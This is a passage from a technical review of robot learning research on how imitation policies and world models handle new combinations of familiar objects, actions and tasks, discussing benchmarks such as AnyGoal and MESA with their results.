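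The required number of combinations also depends on what the policy receives as input. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on only four tasks, with a different object, container and button in each, it usually succeeded on those four but on only 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. They then fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the other 60 rose to 54.7%. This isn't combinatorial generalisation, because the policy had now been trained on all 64 tasks. But one demonstration is very little to learn a task from, which suggests that the policy had already learned the movements but couldn't select the right ones for a new instruction.

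Another experiment supports this explanation. A tracker with access to the true state of the simulation identified the current subtask, and the policy received only that part of the instruction. The policy then did well on new combinations even with few training tasks. The same design failed on tasks where the right container for the first object depended on the instruction for the second, because the policy had not yet received the second instruction.

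Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, also improved results without collecting new combinations. They found that a VLA trained to put yellow cubes on yellow plates and green cubes on green plates may ignore an instruction to put a cube on a plate of the other colour, because the image alone was enough to predict the action in training. Their method, CRAFT, pairs a recorded image with an instruction for a combination that was not demonstrated. It then trains the network to represent the required skill as it does in demonstrations of that skill. Success on new combinations rose for three VLAs in simulation and for one on a real robot.

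All of these robot experiments tested policies, so they show how variety affects a robot's choice of action but are only indirect evidence of how it would affect a world model's predictions. The test with human demonstrations is also weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded on only 12% of familiar combinations and 13% of new ones.

### Training on one type of object at a time

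Duan and colleagues tested a more severe gap, in which every training scene contains objects of a single type. They describe a state as s = f(z, r), where z = (z₁, …, z_n) lists the basic elements present, such as cars and bicycles, r holds attributes such as colour and speed, and f turns these into the full state. Whether a combination is new depends only on z, and an element counts as seen if it appeared at any position in a training list.

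Duan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning algorithms estimate future reward unreliably for unseen combinations. In a driving simulation, they trained agents on a roundabout where the other vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles, then tested them in traffic that mixed the two. CQL, an algorithm that learns from recorded data, estimated much the same future reward for mixed scenes as for familiar ones, as if it had memorised typical estimates from training.

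More exploration can't solve this problem, because the driver can't turn a car into a bicycle. A kitchen robot, however, can create a missing arrangement by moving the objects, as MOTO's robot did during practice.

Duan and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model on successful drives. The model takes each vehicle's type as a separate input and generates the next few states and actions together, and the agent carries out the first action. In mixed traffic it averaged 20.0 crashes, compared with 36.0 for an agent that learned in the training traffic using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A simpler imitation network of about the same size averaged 37.3, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

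The same approach helped less in the video game StarCraft. Duan and colleagues trained agents in teams where every unit was the same type, then tested them in mixed teams. The success rate of a standard multi-agent method fell from 63% to 42% for teams of three, and from 58% to 26% for teams of five. Letting the diffusion model control one unit raised the mixed-team rates to 49% and 32%, though the second gain is close to the variation between runs. For teams of three, the diffusion model reached only 28% without the unit types as input.

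In the opposite test, teams trained on random mixtures of unit types and then played with units of one type. The standard method's success rate fell much less, from 58% to 52% for three units and from 64% to 54% for five. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different teams, but it is consistent with the view that training on varied combinations makes new ones easier to handle.

### One object per demonstration

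Single-object demonstrations contain fewer combinations than the smallest training sets in the experiments that counted them. Kang and colleagues' six templates included every pair of object types, and each of Wang and colleagues' four tasks included all three subtasks. If every demonstration moves only one object, the data contain no pair of moved objects, however many demonstrations there are.

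In the seven-object kitchen, for example, the single-object demonstrations visit eight configurations and never show two objects on together. A different set of eight could show all four joint settings of every pair twice, using one configuration with everything off and seven that each have a different group of four objects on. Each of those seven would take more work to record, but the comparison shows how much the choice of combinations matters even when their number stays the same.

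Some evidence suggests that a model can go from one changed object to two. The L strategy resembles single-object demonstrations because each setting differs from the base in one factor. Combined with earlier robot data, it led to success on 59 of 90 new pairs. However, Gao and colleagues set those factors before the robot moved, and the robot always performed the same task, so it never had to carry out two subtasks that it had seen only separately.

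Kang and colleagues ran a small test of whether a video prediction model can combine motions it has seen only separately. In some training videos a blue square moved while a red ball stayed still, and in others the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. The model then correctly generated a video in which both moved. They present this as an example and give no success rate. Both objects were also visible in every training video. In another example, no training video showed a red ball bouncing, and the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision in the generated videos.

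*UniAction* (2026) presents a similar result for forms of control. Each sample used to train its world model contained only one form, such as a force, a camera movement or a robot pose, but the model could then generate videos that combined several. The evidence is three example videos, and the new combinations are of control signals rather than objects.

These examples make it plausible that a model can combine separate movements when the objects don't affect each other. They give much less reason to expect it to predict contact between two moved objects correctly, because even Kang and colleagues' largest model made errors with contact after training on 60 templates with many collisions. Other robot data might supply some of the missing experience, as BridgeData V2 did for Gao and colleagues. The MESA benchmark, described later, includes a direct test of how data diversity affects generalisation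 from one object to two.

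## World models tested on familiar states and actions in new pairings: AnyGoal

AnyGoal, a benchmark that Nam and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether world models correctly predict the effects of actions when familiar positions and actions are paired in unfamiliar ways. Unlike the video models that Kang and colleagues trained, these models receive a robot's actions as input. Each model is trained on demonstrations of one task, then has to predict and plan in another task with the same objects and physics but a different goal. The demonstrations contain every position and action that the new task needs, but rarely or never in the same pairings.

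Most image-based models did worse on several of the new tasks. When the models received exact positions instead of images, planning held up on every new task without contact but got worse on every new task with contact.

### Four tasks and eight new goals

Push-T is a two-dimensional simulation in which a pusher has to move a T-shaped block onto a T-shaped target. In the demonstrations, the pusher usually heads towards the block when it is far away. In Avoid-T, the pusher has to reach one of four corners without touching the block. The task only requires moving across an open plane, but the pusher often has to move away from the block in places where it approaches the block in the demonstrations.

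| Base task | New goal without contact | New goals with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap in a wall to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | None |
| Push-T: push the block onto the target | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: place the block across the target, turned the opposite way; Push-T Antigoal: push the block off the target into a corner |
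| Insert-Peg: use an arm to put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the target box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and place it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper, leaving the cube alone | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces |

The test set has 400 episodes of each variant. AnyGoal tests whether a model can predict the effect of a familiar action when the robot and one object are in an unfamiliar arrangement. This is more basic than combining two moved objects, which AnyGoal can't test because no task has more than one object to move.

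### Checking that the parts are familiar

For each factor, such as the pusher's position or the block's angle, Nam and colleagues compared the test values with the training values in three ways:

- **Range.** At least 99% of test values must lie between the smallest and largest training values. They skipped this check for angles, which have no natural end point.
- **Distance from the average.** The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a value is from the training average, relative to how much the factor varies in that direction. At least 95% of test values must be closer than the training data's 99th percentile.
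- **Density.** A smoothed histogram estimates how common each value is in training. At least 95% of test values must be at least as common as the training data's first percentile.

Every factor passed in all eight variants. In Avoid-T, 96% to 100% of test values met each requirement. Some factors passed narrowly. In TR-Route, for example, 95.7% of actions met the density requirement.

They then applied the density test to all the factors at once. In Push-T, a combination consists of two numbers for the action, two for the pusher's position and three for the block's position and angle. The threshold is again the first percentile, so 99% of training combinations lie above it. If a much smaller share of a variant's combinations lies above it, many of them are rare in training. Some of these may still appear in a few demonstrations, whereas single-object kitchen recordings contain no combinations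 of two moved objects.

The checks depend on how the researchers divide the scene into factors. In Cube-Diagonal, the gripper's angle and the cube's orientation are each familiar, but the angle between them is new. The benchmark's description calls this a new contact regime. If the relative angle counted as a factor, Cube-Diagonal would fall outside the marginal support. Insert-Peg has a similar problem because the checks cover its five motor commands separately, so a test action can itself be a new combination of commands.

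### How a model can learn to ignore actions

The suspected cause of failure is the shortcut described earlier, in which a model ignores the action and predicts whatever followed the expert's choice. Suppose an expert in state s chooses action a with probability π(a | s), and T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of the next state s′. The demonstrations then show next states with the probabilities

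T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

The action no longer appears on the left-hand side because the formula averages over the expert's choices. A model that uses the shortcut learns T^π instead of T.

For example, suppose a pusher is at position z on a line, with the block at 0. An action a moves the pusher to z + a. The expert always halves the distance to the block, so a = −z/2 and the next position is z/2. A model that predicts z/2 and ignores the action fits every demonstration. From position 8, the expert moves by −4 and the model correctly predicts 4. If a planner instead tries +2 from position 8, the pusher ends up at 10, but the model still predicts 4.

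To look for this behaviour in a trained model, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed and replaced the demonstrated action with others. They measured the model's sensitivity as

S(s) = (1/|A′|) Σ_{a′∈A′} ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

Here, a is the demonstrated action, A′ is a set of nine replacement actions within the range of the data, and φ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. In Push-T, the replacements are no movement and eight small moves in different directions. A score near zero means changing the action hardly changes the prediction.

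Sensitivity was lower in states where the goal strongly constrained the expert, such as when the arm was carrying the peg towards the slot. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the score doesn't compare the model's response with the simulator's, and in some states different actions may really lead to similar results.

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, put the same idea into a theorem. They measure how much a model's predictions improve when it knows the action, and prove that on any set of data this improvement is at most

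I(A; S′ | S)

which is the information that the action A adds about the next state S′ once the current state S is known. If the expert's action depends only on the state, this quantity is zero, however many demonstrations there are. The theorem measures both quantities on the same data, so it doesn't rule out that a model with suitable built-in assumptions could respond correctly to other actions.

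### Results from images

Nam and colleagues tested five world models that take camera images:

- LeWorldModel learns to compress images into latent states and to predict the next latent state.
- Sensorimotor World Model has a similar design, but also learns to work out which action led from one latent state to the next.
- DINO-WM uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder and learns only the prediction.
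- DriftWorld generates future images directly.
- IRASim generates future images by diffusion, in a compressed form.

The planner, the cross-entropy method, tested 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, then executed a 25-step plan in full before planning once more. The goal was the state that a recorded episode reached 25 steps after the start, so success on Stack-T means reaching a nearby point on the way to stacking, not completing the task.

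The table shows how often the planner reached the goal. The number in brackets is the model's prediction error over five simulator steps, relative to its error on the base task.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (base) | 89% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% |
| TR-Route | 81% (1.1×) | 100% (0.3×) | 100% (1.0×) | 73% (0.01×) | 62% (0.9×) |
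| Push-T (base) | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 5% |
| Avoid-T | 27% (1.4×) | 85% (1.6×) | 11% (1.1×) | 0% (0.7×) | 0% (0.8×) |
| Stack-T | 46% (8.0×) | 32% (2.1×) | 41% (2.4×) | 19% (2.5×) | 4% (1.4×) |
| Push-T Antigoal | 57% (4.8×) | 51% (1.9×) | 42% (2.1×) | 14% (1.6×) | 5% (1.1×) |
| Insert-Peg (base) | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| Avoid-Peg | 28% (6.8×) | 74% (1.9×) | 37% (1.4×) | 69% (3.2×) | 35% (1.0×) |
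| Extract-Peg | 6% (4.4×) | 24% (3.0×) | 11% (1.3×) | 19% (2.6×) | 9% (1.1×) |
| Cube (base) | 31% | 73% | 60% | 31% | 11% |
| Cube-Hop | 7% (22.5×) | 75% (84.0×) | 89% (1.5×) | 49% (1.4×) | 6% (1.2×) |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27% (1.7×) | 52% (5.8×) | 55% (1.1×) | 35% (1.1×) | 7% (1.0×) |

Avoid-T caused some of the largest drops, even though the pusher only has to move through open space. Sensorimotor World Model was the exception, doing at least as well on all four variants without contact as on their base tasks, but it lost 21 to 53 points on the four with contact. Its extra objective forces the latent states to preserve the effects of actions, which would help if the other models don't capture them well. It also receives one past frame instead of three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective's effect.

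Prediction error was a poor guide to planning success. DriftWorld's error was lower on Avoid-T than on Push-T, but its planning success fell from 43% to zero. Its error is averaged over all pixels in the image, and the pusher occupies only a small part of the image. Sensorimotor World Model's error was 84 times higher on Cube-Hop than on Cube, yet planning was as successful on Cube-Hop as on Cube. Nam and colleagues suggest that planning can tolerate prediction errors when the goal is in open space, because many paths lead to it.

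A familiar pusher position and a familiar block position can together produce an image unlike any in the demonstrations, and the encoder may represent it incorrectly before the model predicts anything. TwoRoom avoids this problem because only the agent's position changes, so the images in TR-Route resemble those in training. Three of the five models still planned worse on TR-Route, although none had a prediction error more than 8% above its base level. The planner measures distance to the goal in the model's representation, which may not reflect distance in the room.

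### Results from exact states

To separate prediction errors from perception errors, Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors on the simulator's exact positions, angles and other task variables. Each takes its design from one or more of the image-based models. LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model share a prediction network, so one predictor represents both.

| Task | LeWorldModel design | DINO-WM design | DriftWorld design |
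|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (base) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| TR-Route | 100% (0.05×) | 100% (1.0×) | 100% (0.01×) |
| Push-T (base) | 93% | 92% | 89% |
| Avoid-T | 100% (1.2×) | 99% (1.3×) | 99% (1.3×) |
| Stack-T | 71% (476×) | 67% (116×) | 54% (70×) |
| Push-T Antigoal | 81% (52×) | 81% (13×) | 76% (20×) |
| Insert-Peg (base) | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| Avoid-Peg | 92% (1.5×) | 89% (0.6×) | 81% (0.1×) |
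| Extract-Peg | 17% (54×) | 25% (20×) | 19% (3.6×) |
| Cube (base) | 30% | 21% | 25% |
| Cube-Hop | 95% (14×) | 58% (30×) | 79% (0.1×) |
| Cube-Diagonal | 19% (940×) | 11% (1,026×) | 19% (0.6×) |

All three predictors learned from Push-T demonstrations and reached at least 99% of the Avoid-T goals, so the demonstrations must contain enough variation to learn how actions move the pusher. Narrow expert behaviour may still make image-based models less sensitive to actions, but it can't be the only reason LeWorldModel fell to 27%. Difficulty interpreting new images, or planning in a learned representation, probably played a large part.

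In the variants with contact, planning got worse in all 12 comparisons, and prediction error rose by a factor of 13 to 1,026 in ten of them. Perception can't explain these failures because the predictors received the exact state.

The largest ratios partly reflect very small errors on the base task. The predictor with LeWorldModel's design had a mean squared error of 0.000056 on Cube, so a 940-fold increase brought it to about 0.053. The DriftWorld design's error fell from 0.052 on Cube to about 0.030 on Cube-Diagonal. Its ratio of 0.6 is low because its error on Cube was already high, so the ratio is not evidence of better generalisation.

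The variants also differ from their base tasks in difficulty. On Cube-Hop, the cube only has to stay where it is, which helps explain why one predictor's success rose from 30% to 95% while its error grew 14-fold. Contact-rich variants may instead be harder than their base tasks. All the models trained only on the base tasks, so the results don't show how well a model would do after training on the variants. The contrast between open space and contact is consistent across predictors, but the size of each drop reflects both the new pairings and the difficulty of the task.

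Exact positions didn't always help the planner either. On the Cube base task, Sensorimotor World Model, which works from images, reached 73% of goals, while the best exact-state predictor reached 30%. This may be because the exact-state planner scored a plan by its distance from the goal in all 15 variables, including the gripper's velocity, which didn't count towards success.

### When a new combination is predictable

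A model can predict a combination it has never seen if it has learned the right rules and those rules determine what happens in the new combination. The simplest case is additive, where each part makes its own contribution to the result. Suppose f(z₁, z₂) describes a scene with two objects in states z₁ and z₂, and

f(z₁, z₂) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two contributions. If z₁⁰ and z₂⁰ are the objects' starting states, it follows that

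f(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁, z₂⁰) + f(z₁⁰, z₂) − f(z₁⁰, z₂⁰)

Each term on the right describes a scene in which at most one object has left its starting state, so single-object recordings can provide everything needed to predict the scene in which both objects have left theirs.

Wiedemer and colleagues prove a more general result for smooth functions, which also covers parts that combine in other ways, such as one shape hiding another. For the result to apply, the model must use the same combining rule as the real process and fit the training data exactly. The training data must include every value of each part and enough combinations to determine each part's full contribution. The model's parts must also match the real ones at one starting point.

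Expert demonstrations can break these conditions even when the additive assumption is true. In the example of the pusher on a line, the true rule z + a and the false rule z/2 + 0 × a are both additive, and both fit the demonstrations because the action never varies independently of the position. A single recording in which the expert moves by −3 from position 8 would rule out the false rule, because the pusher would end up at 5 and the false rule predicts 4.

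Contact isn't additive, because moving the pusher to the right moves the block only if the pusher is touching the block's left side. Nam and colleagues therefore divide the world into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within each regime, they assume every factor changes according to a rule with only a few inputs. For example, in free motion the pusher's next position depends on its current position and the action, but not on the block. In contact, the block's next position depends on the pusher, the action and the block's position and angle.

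Their proposition covers a model that has identified these rules and can tell which regime applies. If the new task gives each rule only inputs that it met in training, in the same regime, then the model's error satisfies

‖T̂(z, a) − T(z, a)‖ ≤ √(Σₖ εₖ²)

Here T̂(z, a) is the predicted next state, T(z, a) is the true one, and εₖ is the largest error of the rule for factor k on its training inputs. Three rules with errors of at most 0.1 each would give a total error of at most about 0.17, even if the scene as a whole is unusual. The guarantee fails if any rule receives a combination of inputs that was not in its training data.

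This plausibly explains the results with exact states. The block's position varies between Push-T demonstrations, so the pusher has probably moved in many directions from most places. Avoid-T changes where the block is during each movement, but the rule for free motion doesn't depend on the block's position. Stack-T needs pushes that turn the block the opposite way, so the contact rule may receive unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

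The proposition depends mostly on its assumptions. Nam and colleagues present it as one sufficient condition and don't argue that demonstrations alone reveal the rules. To find the rules, a model may need further assumptions, such as the assumption in equivariant models that objects share rules.

An experiment by Pitis and colleagues shows how much the right assumption can help. In a two-dimensional navigation task, horizontal and vertical movements were independent except in one corner of the space. Recordings showed paths from left to right and from bottom to top. A model without built-in structure had the lowest error on familiar data, at 0.14, but its error rose to 0.95 on new combinations of familiar parts. A model that received the correct pattern of influences had errors of 0.23 and 0.33. On completely random states and actions, where the parts themselves could be unfamiliar, even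 this model's error reached 2.03. (All errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 100.)

### Finding and filling the gaps

If structure isn't enough to predict what happens in a new combination, the remaining options are to recognise unreliable predictions and to collect better data. Hansen and Wang (2026) studied both in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks and looked for hallucinations, which are predictions that look plausible but don't match what the simulator does.

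AnyGoal distinguishes three kinds of model failure: the model can misread the image, ignore the action, or drift into an impossible scene after several steps. To detect ignored actions, AnyGoal shuffles the actions among training examples and measures how much the prediction error rises. If the error rises by less than 10%, the action counts as ignored.

The simulator's true outcome isn't available while a robot is planning, so they also developed three warning signs that need only the model:

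1. Decode a predicted latent state into an image and encode it again. A large change suggests that the prediction doesn't correspond to a realistic image.
2. Measure how much the prediction changes during the later steps of generating it.
3. Generate the prediction several times from different random noise and measure how much the results differ.

Each measure is divided by the typical amount of movement in the scene, because fast scenes would otherwise look unreliable. All three measures correlated with the accuracy of predicted videos, with an absolute value of about 0.8. They also distinguished ignored actions from other cases, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

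Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Distance from the nearest training examples, a more direct measure of coverage, scored only 0.81 for ignored actions and 0.73 for impossible scenes. The amount of movement in a scene scored 0.93 for impossible scenes, about the same as the three warning signs. Distance may be a crude measure of coverage, or other causes may matter too.

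Sampling every task equally often, instead of every video frame, made the model more sensitive to actions and its predicted videos more accurate. The researchers then collected 50 new recordings for each of ten unseen tasks, choosing actions for which the first warning sign was high. Further training on these recordings raised the planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 after training on the same number of expert or human recordings.

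Recordings of random actions lowered the score to 0.228, although they made the predicted videos more accurate. Each score comes from only 30 episodes, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The ten tasks were also new environments rather than controlled recombinations like those in AnyGoal.

Bateman and colleagues collect data by rewarding a robot for transitions that reveal which action it took and for visiting states that are rare in the existing data. In Push-T, they added 500 episodes collected this way to about 3,000 expert ones. The resulting world model predicted the pusher's movement at least as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

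The benefit was much smaller for the block than for the pusher. In one test, a policy pushed the block away from its usual target, much as in Push-T Antigoal. The new episodes raised the share of the pusher's pixels that the model predicted correctly from 29.7% to 37.5%, but raised the block's share only from 19.0% to 20.1%. With 300,000 expert episodes, the block's share was 28.2%. Models trained on more varied actions seem to learn how the pusher moves sooner than they learn the effects of contact.

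A planner can also check the data before it trusts a world model. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, compare the planner with a rule that always takes some fixed action b. Their certificate is

Cert_b = E[û_π − û_b] − ε̂ ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖

The first term is the planner's average advantage over b, as predicted by the world model. The second allows for the model's mistakes by multiplying its estimated error ε̂ by the difference between two sets of weights, α̂_b and α̂_π, which are large for actions that are rare in the data. The model passes if the result is above a small negative tolerance for every b.

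In simulated tabletop pushing, decisions that passed a scene-by-scene version of this test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. Regret is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one available. The good decisions couldn't be identified from the visual quality of the predicted videos.

When a model fails, Kim and colleagues first give rare pairs of scene and action more weight in training. This can help if the data contain a few examples of a pair, but if they contain none, the method collects new recordings. The test is conservative in the same way as MOTO's disagreement penalty, because it treats poorly covered actions as unreliable even if the model predicts them correctly. If no demonstration moves two kitchen objects together, the method would probably collect new recordings, even if the model could already combine what it had learned about each one.

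## From one object to two: imitation policies on the MESA benchmark

Showing that a world model helps with new combinations requires a comparison with policies that lack one. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven such policies, all trained by imitation, in a simulation where the robot picks up only one object in each training demonstration but has to place two in some test tasks. The best policy, the VLA π0.5, put familiar objects in new receptacles about as reliably as it completed similar training tasks, but it almost never placed two objects in one attempt.

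### The training tasks

In the single-arm version of the benchmark, a robot arm works at a table. The training set has 70 tasks with 100 demonstrations each, or 7,000 in all. PAIR Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, lists the tasks in *Task suites*. In 41 tasks, the robot puts one object in or on a receptacle, such as a fish in a pan. In 17, it opens a drawer, cabinet, box or microwave and puts an object inside. In the other 12, it puts an object into something already open and then closes it. Many demonstrations therefore contain two subtasks, but none involves picking up two objects.

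Software generated these demonstrations from 1,125 human recordings of 80 tasks. It cuts each recording into segments, such as grasping an apple, and adapts them to new object positions. If T_o and T_e are the recorded poses of the object and the gripper, and T̃_o is the object's pose in the new scene, the new gripper pose is

T̃_e = T̃_o T_o⁻¹ T_e

This keeps the gripper in the same position relative to the object. The software can also join segments from different tasks. For example, it can combine the grasp from a recording of putting an apple in a drawer with the placement from a recording of putting a banana on a plate. The result is a demonstration of putting an apple on a plate.

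The software has access to every object's exact position, but the policies receive only two camera images, the arm's joint positions, the gripper opening and the written instruction. Each scene also contains objects and receptacles from other training tasks, so a policy can't tell what to do from the images alone. In an earlier draft, Wilcox and colleagues report that π0.5's success on new combinations fell from 46.7% to zero when they replaced the instructions with random ones.

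### New pairings and new sequences

The test of new combinations has 20 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Twelve have a familiar structure but a new pairing. For example, the robot must put an apple on a plate after training on putting apples on a tray and cheese on a plate. The other eight have an unfamiliar structure. Four require the robot to place two objects, and four require it to open something, put an object inside and close it again.

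π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of attempts at the training tasks and 46.7% at the new combinations. Averaging the published results by type of task shows where the difference comes from.

| Type of task | π0.5, training tasks | π0.5, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Place one object | 71.0% (41 tasks) | 69.5% (8 tasks) |
| Open, then place | 54.1% (17 tasks) | 57.0% (4 tasks) |
| Place, then close | 47.0% (12 tasks) | None |
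| Open, place, then close | None | 33.0% (4 tasks) |
| Place two objects | None | 4.5% (4 tasks) |

New pairings barely lowered π0.5's success rate, and the whole drop came from the eight tasks with an unfamiliar structure. Seven of the 12 new pairings had success rates above 70%, and the highest was 84%, for putting the apple on the plate. The lowest was 34%, for putting a cup in the left side of a dish drainer. In training, the cup always went in the right side, so the policy had to respond to one changed word.

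Data leakage can't explain the good results. PAIR Lab's *Available Datasets* warns that an older release of the training set included two of the 12 new pairings, the cup in the drainer and a jar of jam in a cabinet. Leaving these two out of the average raises π0.5's score on the new pairings from 65.3% to 67.6%.

The other policies built on vision-language models show the same pattern at lower success rates. π0 is an earlier version of π0.5, and π0-FAST is a variant that outputs actions as a sequence of discrete symbols. PG-FM has the same design as π0 but was not pretrained on robot data. GR00T-N1.6 is a VLA from Nvidia.

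| Policy | Training tasks | New pairings | Open, place, close | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.8% | 65.3% | 33.0% | 4.5% |
| π0-FAST | 46.5% | 45.3% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| π0 | 43.1% | 43.8% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| PG-FM | 30.7% | 29.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 25.0% | 24.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

PG-FM also did about as well on new pairings as on its training tasks, without first training on large collections of robot data. π0.5 and π0 had that training before Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned them, and the data may have included some of the supposedly new pairings. PG-FM's result helps to rule out such exposure as the explanation for their performance.

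A diffusion policy trained from scratch scored only 1.6% on the training tasks, so its 0.3% on new combinations is little evidence about generalisation. The seventh policy has no single-arm result because of a programming error.

### Two objects in one pan

On the four two-object tasks, π0.5 had success rates of 4% (broccoli and a mushroom on a cutting board), 2% (cheese and a mug on a tray), 12% (a lemon and a lime in a basket) and 0% (fish and garlic in a pan).

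The fish and garlic task is the cleanest test because the training set includes both "put the fish in the pan" and "put the garlic in the pan". π0.5 succeeded at these separately in 72% and 78% of attempts. If the two placements were independent, it would complete both in about 28 of 50 attempts (56%), but it never did. The other three tasks also require new pairings of object and receptacle, but the single-object results suggest that this adds little difficulty.

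Scores were much higher on all but one of the tasks with opening and closing. π0.5 scored 46% with a carrot in a drawer, 44% with an apple in a box and 40% with a mushroom in a drawer. The full sequences are new, but some training demonstrations go from opening to placing and others from placing to closing. Both include a similar state, with an object inside an open container, so the tasks are close to stitching.

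The training demonstrations contain no such link between two objects. Every demonstration of putting fish in the pan ends once the fish is there. The robot then has to reach for the garlic with the fish in the pan and its arm above it, a handoff state from which no demonstration continues. The two-object kitchen example has the same gap.

Familiar links don't guarantee success either. π0.5 succeeded in only 2% of attempts at the fourth sequence, which was to open the microwave, put a potato in and close it. But it had succeeded in 38% of attempts when the microwave was already open, and in 50% to 64% when it had to open the microwave and put other food inside. The published results don't show which step failed.

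### Wrong task or unfinished task

π0.5 may have failed the two-object tasks because it misread the instruction, or because it placed one object and didn't continue. Wilcox and colleagues have a measure that partly separates misreading from other failures. After each failed attempt, the simulator checks whether the robot completed some other task that the scene allowed, such as putting an apple in the basket when the instruction asked for an orange. The language-following rate is

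L = S / (S + D)

where S is the share of attempts that complete the requested task and D is the share that complete a different one. It is the probability that the robot did the right task, given that it completed any.

For π0.5, L was 87.6% on the training tasks and 81.5% on the new combinations. Solving the formula for D gives wrong-task rates of about 9% and 11%. The share of attempts that completed neither the requested task nor a recognised alternative rose much more, from 28% to 43%, so these attempts account for most of the extra failures on new combinations. When π0.5 picked up the wrong object, it often confused objects that look alike, such as apples and tomatoes.

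Wilcox and colleagues don't report wrong-task completions separately for each task, but the totals give a limit for the two-object tasks. π0.5 completed a wrong task in about 106 of its 1,000 attempts at new combinations. It succeeded in nine of its 200 attempts at two-object tasks. Even if all 106 wrong completions were among those 200 attempts, about 85 attempts would have completed neither the right task nor a wrong one. The true number is probably higher, because some of the wrong completions presumably happened in the other 16 tasks.

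In those attempts, the robot may have put the fish in the pan and stopped, dropped the garlic on the way, or failed to act on an instruction that named two objects. The measure doesn't count partial completion, as Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't distinguish these cases. Stopping after the first object fits the training data best, but confirming this would require counting how often one object reached the receptacle. The RoboCombine experiments, described next, examine the boundary between subtasks more closely.

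### More varied training tasks

Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether more variety would help. They added ten demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks, which roughly doubled the training data, and kept the number of training steps the same. The extra tasks paired the verbs from the original 70 tasks with different objects, and none overlapped with the test tasks.

Success on new combinations hardly changed, going from 46.7% to 45.6% for π0.5 and from 27.5% to 28.8% for π0. Neither change was statistically significant. On the original training tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 62.8% to 59.0%. This drop was significant in the paired test in Wilcox and colleagues' appendix, although their main text describes π0.5's changes as not significant.

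This result differs from Wang and colleagues' experiment with objects, containers and buttons, where more varied tasks helped a great deal, probably because the variety added different things. Their policy had already seen full sequences and needed only more pairings. In MESA, 70 tasks were already enough to make new pairings about as easy as familiar ones. The remaining difficulty was with the sequences, and the extra tasks apparently included no demonstrations with two objects.

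The fixed number of training steps also meant that the policies trained less on each original demonstration, which may have hidden a small benefit. More demonstrations of the same tasks helped modestly. In the earlier draft, π0.5 scored 40.0% on new combinations with ten demonstrations per task and 46.7% with a hundred.

A more informative experiment would add demonstrations of a few pairs of objects and test the policy on other pairs. The benchmark's software could probably generate these demonstrations, because its template for placement tasks accepts several objects.

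### Two arms and a general-purpose agent

The two-arm version of the benchmark has 57 training tasks, 6,833 demonstrations and 15 new combinations. π0.5 was again the best policy trained on the demonstrations, with 68.7% on the training tasks and 37.5% on the new combinations.

Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without training it on the benchmark's demonstrations. At each turn, the model receives the instruction, three camera images, the state of both arms and the number of steps left. It replies with target positions for one or both grippers, and conventional control software moves the arms there. The model can take up to 170 turns. It takes about 13 times as long as the simulated movements, which is too slow for real-time use.

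The agent made ten attempts at each task, compared with 50 for π0.5.

| New combinations, two arms | π0.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Place one object (5 tasks) | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Open, then place (2 tasks) | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| Open, place, then close (5 tasks) | 14.8% | 12.0% |
| Place two objects (3 tasks) | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| All 15 tasks | 37.5% | 34.7% |

The agent nearly matched π0.5 overall and did better with two objects, completing 6 of 30 attempts against 2 of 150, but this isn't clear evidence that it is better at continuing to a second object. Fish and broccoli, which appear in two of the three tasks, don't appear in the two-arm training tasks, so π0.5 also had to handle unfamiliar objects there. In the only task where training covered both objects, a lemon and a lime in a basket, the agent succeeded once in 10 attempts and π0.5 once in 50, which is too few attempts to distinguish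 the two rates.

The agent had no demonstrations to generalise from, so these combinations were not held out from it as they were from π0.5. As a reference point, its results show that two-object tasks are possible from camera images within the benchmark's time limit, but much harder than placing one object, even for a system that hasn't learned to stop after the first.

### The missing world model

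None of the systems in these experiments has an explicit world model, so the results don't show whether one would help. A fair test would be to train a world model on the same 7,000 demonstrations and run it from the same starting arrangements, which Wilcox and colleagues have released. The two-object tasks leave the most room for improvement, since π0.5 succeeded in 4.5% of attempts. On new pairings of one object with one receptacle, a world model would have to improve on a policy that already does as well as in training.

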